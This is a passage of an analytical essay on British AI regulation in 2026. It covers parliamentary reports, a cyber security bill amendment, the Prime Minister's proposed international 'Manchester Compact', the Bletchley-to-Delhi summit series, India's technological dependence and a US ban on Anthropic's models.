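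In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights examined the protections DSIT had been relying on and found problems both before and after systems reach the public. The report has sections on testing before products go on the market, uncertain legal liability and the lack of effective remedies for people harmed. It has cross-party authority but is not wholly separate from the campaign, since four of the committee's 12 members, including Sobel, are on ControlAI's list.

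The Guardian published another story on the subject on 18 September, *A critical moment: concern UK is not up to speed in acting on AI risks*. Whether Booth wrote it is unconfirmed.

### The clause in the cyber bill

The narrower measure was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers had designed to protect essential services from attack. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the amendment to 19 October and reports that the government wanted to understand how cyber incidents involving AI occur and stop them happening again. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an act) and consultation with industry would follow.

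Smith read the new clause much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier, for instance if an energy company or data centre used its model. If she is right, the government has come closer than before to binding rules on frontier developers, without holding the consultation it promised in 2024.

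Smith objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. That is a fair complaint about a power of this size. But the bill remained open to change for longer than she feared. On 30 November it had yet to pass, and the government was planning a further amendment, on whether the new rules should cover its own services.

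A cyber security law would also leave much of the debate over frontier AI unaddressed. It could cover a model that helps run a power station, but it would do little to address Croft's concern about mental health or Berry's wish for an off switch in every model above a certain power.

### Ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which oversees the new department, opened a long-term inquiry on 13 October. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former OpenAI and Anthropic employees testified first about why they had left. MPs then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and afterwards questioned AISI and government officials. The inquiry heard from a broader set of witnesses than Booth had been able to fit into a news story.

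The committee agreed its first report four weeks later and published it on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the British system:

- no definition of acceptable harm or thresholds for risk
- no statutory power to gain access to models
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
- too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release
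- no requirement for evidence of safety before release
- no mandatory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt deployment
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
- inadequate liability and redress
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

The first gap is the same as Berry's tripwire problem, since somebody has to decide where the line is. The eighth gap mostly concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. A regulator has no practical way to recall copies once people have downloaded them.

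The fourth gap weakens DSIT's old reply the most. Companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. Rules at the point of use cannot cover this because it happens inside the company, before any hospital or bank has a product to use. It would also be hard to regulate through a British law because, as the committee acknowledged, most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could ban the sale of an untested model in Britain much more easily than it could supervise how a company in San Francisco develops one.

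The committee did not think one law would be enough. It wanted ministers to explain how five approaches would fit together: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about the model's safety. Ministers usually have two months to reply to such a report, so their reply would be due by the middle of January 2027.

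### Burnham's answer to the institute

The AISI letter of 29 November reached Burnham the day before he appeared at the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons committees question the prime minister. In a passage Burnham read aloud, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not know how far this would go, or whether AI might eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement.

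Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, was among the questioners and published a transcript of the exchange, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In it, the prime minister gives four principles. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

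Burnham added that people at the leading companies had told him intervention was needed. This complicates Miotti's account that the industry lobbies for delay, although a company can ask for global guardrails while resisting a particular national law.

Three of the principles correspond to gaps the committee had named, but Burnham presented them as the start of an international conversation. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham would chair, and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" through the G20. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so cooperation would remain voluntary. The only legislation he promised was the cyber bill.

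In *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026), the journalist Shehab Khan objected that "principles are not laws" and noted that the government had still not committed to new legislation on AI. Burnham's defenders can reply that the developers are abroad and that an agreement among the large powers would achieve more. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) describes the G20 presidency as an opportunity for Britain, but only if the United States and China take part. Even without an international agreement, Parliament could give AISI a right to test models offered in Britain, as Olney called for in 2025.

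The table sets out the powers that British law contained in early December 2026 and those that were only proposals.

| Power or duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data protection, equality and sector rules for organisations that use AI | In law |
| Copyright limits on training models in the UK | In law, enforced mainly through civil claims |
| Testing of frontier models by AISI before release | Voluntary; no statutory right of access |
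| Inspection and testing of AI developers on cyber security grounds | Proposed in the government's clause to the cyber bill |
| Reporting of serious cyber-attacks within 24 hours | Proposed in the cyber bill, for essential services, data centres and IT providers |
| Reporting of AI incidents by frontier developers | No general duty; a gap in the committee's report and one of Burnham's principles |
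| Power to halt a dangerous model | Proposed by peers; a gap in the committee's report |
| Ban on developing superintelligence | Proposed in Sobel's bill, without government support |

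## The international summits and Booth's report from Delhi

Burnham's plan for a G20 agreement follows four international summits on AI. Britain hosted the first, co-hosted the second, refused to sign the statement at the third and signed the declaration at the fourth. Booth reported from the fourth, in Delhi in February 2026. He wrote mainly about India's dependence on American technology rather than the catastrophic risks that had led governments to meet at the first summit, at Bletchley Park.

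### From Bletchley to Delhi

At the first summit, held at Bletchley in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. Participants already disagreed about which risks should come first. They thought misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, but some saw AI's wider effects on society as an urgent threat in their own right.

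At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. These limits resemble the "tripwires" that Jonathan Berry later described to Booth, except that each company sets its own and no authority can enforce them. Governments also agreed to connect their safety institutes through an international network.

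At the Paris summit in February 2025, the agenda widened to sustainability, human rights and inclusion, and Britain and the US both declined to sign the final statement. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, says the British government thought the text unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. By contrast, JD Vance, the US vice-president, wanted more discussion of AI's opportunities and warned that Europe's heavy regulation could hold back innovation. Dan Milmo and Eleni Courea, not Booth, reported the refusal for the Guardian. Days after the summit, ministers replaced "safety" with "security" in AISI's name.

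The Delhi summit was much larger, with about 600,000 people attending in person. Ninety-two countries, this time including Britain and the US, endorsed a declaration on voluntary, inclusive and ethical AI governance. Thirteen developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to improve how they test those systems in underrepresented languages. Singh and colleagues counted how often each summit's declaration referred to AI safety.

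| Summit | Endorsed by | UK and US | References to "AI safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both signed | 15 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Both signed | 14 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Neither signed | 6 |
| Delhi, February 2026 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Both signed | 0 |

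Word counts are crude evidence, since the declarations differ in length and the Bletchley summit had "AI Safety" in its title. The companies' promises are better evidence. In Seoul they said they would not release some models. In Delhi they offered usage statistics and language tests, which are useful but would not stop the release of a dangerous model.

Britain's two decisions are hard to reconcile. It rejected the Paris text as too weak on security and governance, then a year later signed a voluntary declaration in Delhi that didn't mention safety. The Delhi text did address the security of AI systems, which ministers could cite as a partial defence. But Britain also made the same choice as the US at both summits. Two decisions are too few to prove that it was following Washington, but they are consistent with the Guardian's earlier report that ministers had delayed the frontier AI bill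 to stay aligned with the Trump administration.

### India's bargain

In his 20 February dispatch, *AI hit*, Booth (2026) considered whether India could import AI to improve the lives of its 1.4 billion people without becoming a "vassal state" again. He opened by noting that India will mark 80 years of independence from Britain in August 2027, at about the time when Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, forecasts that "early versions of true super intelligence" could emerge. In the same week, Altman also predicted that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside datacentres than outside them. The anniversary is a good opening for a story about sovereignty, but the coincidence of dates is too neat to rely on as a forecast.

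Booth questioned Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, about digital colonialism, the worry that a country which relies on foreign companies for an essential technology gives up some control over its own affairs. He also reported warnings from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and replies from the companies. Including both sides made this report fairer than his December story on ControlAI's campaign, in which no AI company responded.

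He also covered Pax Silica, a US-led agreement to protect supply chains, including those for chips and critical minerals. India formally joined on the day his dispatch appeared. Japan and South Korea are also members, according to The News' *Modi's chaotic AI summit showed India's clout and constraints*. Membership may help India get hardware, but a supply-chain agreement does not oblige an American company or the American government to keep a model available to Indian users.

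How India gets its models will partly determine how dependent it becomes. If a hospital uses a model through an American company's servers, the company can withdraw it overnight. If the hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, nobody can easily take it back, although the hospital still needs chips and someone who can maintain the system. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, argued for the second approach at the summit, saying that technology benefits the world only when people share it and open its source code.

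India may also have more bargaining power than the word "vassal" suggests. One of the Carnegie India essays recommends finding bottlenecks in the supply chain, such as the packaging and testing of processors, and using India's strength there in negotiations, rather than trying to match the leading powers' computing capacity. Brenda Mulele Gunde of the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development told The News that India could catch up by using AI across its whole population, in farming, education and health, rather than by outspending the US and China on frontier models. Her advice would bring benefits sooner, but on its own it would leave India more reliant on whoever supplies the models.

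### Twenty-five per cent a year

To convey the possible gains, the dispatch cites growth of 25% a year over ten years and includes a comparison with Greece. The arithmetic is sound. An economy growing at that rate would be about 9.3 times as large after ten years. At market exchange rates, India's output per person was about $2,700 in 2024 and Greece's was about $24,600. Multiplying India's figure by 9.3 gives roughly $25,100, just above Greece's.

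That would put India level with Greece as it is now, but if Greece grew by 2% a year it would reach about $30,000 in a decade. India's population is growing by a little under 1% a year, which would bring its figure per person down to around $23,000. On the other hand, prices are much lower in India, and after adjusting for them Greece's lead is only about fourfold. Growth of 25% a year would close that gap in about six years.

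The assumption of 25% annual growth is much more doubtful than the multiplication. India has lately grown at 6% or 7% a year, and a decade at 6.5% would not quite double its output. China averaged about 10% in its fastest decades, enough to multiply output by 2.6 in ten years. No large economy has come near 25% for a decade, so the comparison illustrates what an extraordinary claim about AI would imply and should not be read as a forecast for India.

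The figure also doesn't answer Booth's question about dependence, because gross domestic product includes the profits that foreign-owned businesses earn in India, even if they send the money home. India could therefore reach Greece's output per person while American shareholders collected a good part of the gain.

### What Britain was doing in Delhi

The dispatch does not cover Britain's position, AISI or binding rules, although the summit produced news on all three. David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, led a British delegation. The government's press release, *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), put growth, jobs and public services first, an agenda very different from the one Britain had set at Bletchley. Narayan argued that governments should invest in understanding AI before they legislate, and offered AISI as a model for doing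 so, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. AISI also announced work with the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs on AI agents, generated speech and how people interact with them, according to *India AI Impact Summit Day 3*, an account by the British technology trade body techUK.

No known report from Delhi under Booth's byline fills the gap. The Guardian's *Macron Defends EU AI Rules and Vows Crackdown on Child ‘Digital Abuse’* (2026), published the day before his dispatch, deals with regulation, but it is unconfirmed whether he wrote it. In it, French president Emmanuel Macron defends European rules against Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had promised to keep ranting against laws that hamper entrepreneurs. Altman calls for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The story does not mention Britain or AISI either.

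Leaving Britain out was reasonable in a dispatch about India. But Booth's readers missed a useful comparison, because Narayan was recommending an institute whose access to American models depended on American companies' consent.

### Retreat or wider agenda

Booth's emphasis on power differs from a common account of the summits as a retreat from safety. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that interest in significant regulation had waned. It also cited predictions from the heads of the leading companies that AI could match or exceed human abilities within a few years. On this view, governments were losing interest in rules just as the need for them was growing, and the Delhi commitments support it.

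Singh and colleagues acknowledge the case for a wider summit agenda. Most countries will never build a frontier model, but they will have to decide which ones to use, how to power the datacentres and whether the systems work in their citizens' languages. A summit devoted to the most extreme risks gives these countries little to do except endorse the conclusions of the few countries that have the leading developers. The wider agenda brought many of them in, and Delhi's working group on safe and trusted AI proposed a shared store of testing methods for poorer countries.

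Some of this is also safety work. A safeguard that developers have tested only in English may fail in Hindi, so better language testing could prevent real harm. The critics may undervalue what the newcomers brought, but they are right that a wider agenda did not require weaker promises. In Delhi the companies agreed to test in more languages but did not strengthen what they had promised in Seoul, and they could have done both.

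Booth's approach brings out a dependence that both accounts tend to miss. If the leading developers are all abroad, a country relies on foreigners for its safety as well as its software, because a company in California and officials in Washington decide which safeguards are good enough. Four months after Delhi, the company and the officials showed how much this could matter.

### Eighteen days without Fable

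On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company responded by disabling them for everyone, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) in Fortune. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The US government lifted it on 30 June.

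Journalist.net's *Robert Booth* page credits him with a Guardian story on the end of the ban. According to its summary, officials had feared that the models could assist sophisticated cyber-attacks, but relented once they judged Anthropic's strengthened safeguards sufficient. OpenAI had delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Altman criticised official control over which customers a company could serve.

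The order applied to "any foreign national", whether from a rival country or a friendly one. India had joined Pax Silica in February, and Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, but Indian and British customers would not have been exempt in June. Read literally, the order also covered British officials testing the models for safety. AISI was running tests on Mythos 5 again by late July.

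The US government had also stopped a frontier model until its maker improved the safeguards, which no summit had managed to do. British ministers had no such power, as the Commons business committee pointed out in November. The episode is partly encouraging for anyone who wants governments to be able to halt dangerous models, but the countries that lost access had no say in when the ban started or what would end it.

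British MPs were concerned that the American restrictions had increased the risks to British sovereignty, according to the summary of a Guardian story of 7 July about a possible freeze on new datacentres in Scotland. The story is also on journalist.net's list for Booth. A cross-party committee wanted the incoming Burnham government to adopt a clear international technology strategy. Nearly half the firms that the £500m Sovereign AI Fund had supported were ultimately under American control.

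Building more at home is also difficult. The 24 very large datacentres planned in Scotland would together use more than one and a half times the country's peak electricity demand, according to AInauten News' *Scotland could freeze datacentre projects in challenge to UK’s AI strategy*. In a briefing for a July debate, the House of Lords Library (2026) noted that Britain had no explicit strategy for digital sovereignty but had tried to develop some abilities of its own while working with other countries. Some experts consider complete independence unrealistic.

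A more modest aim would be to keep hospitals and government departments running if a foreign model becomes unavailable. They could use several suppliers and keep an open-weight model in reserve. An open-weight model is a good fallback because it can't be withdrawn once released, but that is also why the business committee wanted stronger safeguards on open-weight releases.

### The G20 and Geneva

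*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker that could use its G20 presidency to arrange a global AI agreement. By the end of November he was calling the agreement the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

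Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, wants global guardrails against loss of control of AI. The US and China could sign an agreement, since both endorsed the Bletchley and Delhi declarations, but getting them to sign a binding one will be much harder. Burnham wants independent experts to check on developers, but in Delhi the American delegation warned against centralised control of AI (Forster, 2026).

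Shared standards might overcome this objection. Each country's institute could check its own developers against a common set of tests, with no world body in charge. Washington would keep control over American companies, and other governments would know how those companies had been tested. But those governments would still have to trust the results, and a country that fears falling behind has a reason to be lenient with its own developers.

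Britain is also weakening its negotiating position by putting international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, a priority reported in Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A British law might annoy the governments that ministers need to persuade, but without one, ministers would be asking those governments to accept independent checks that Britain has not made compulsory at home. Breese had observed in October that the government wanted to lead the world on AI rules but was struggling to agree how far they should go.

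If the US or China refuses, Britain could still work with countries in a similar position. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) recommends that Britain help them cooperate. They could pool their testing and negotiate together for assured access to American models, which would address the weakness exposed in June. But they could not stop a dangerous training run in California or Beijing. The next summit in the Bletchley series takes place in Geneva in 2027, during Britain's G20 presidency, so ministers will be able to try either approach at the G20 as well.
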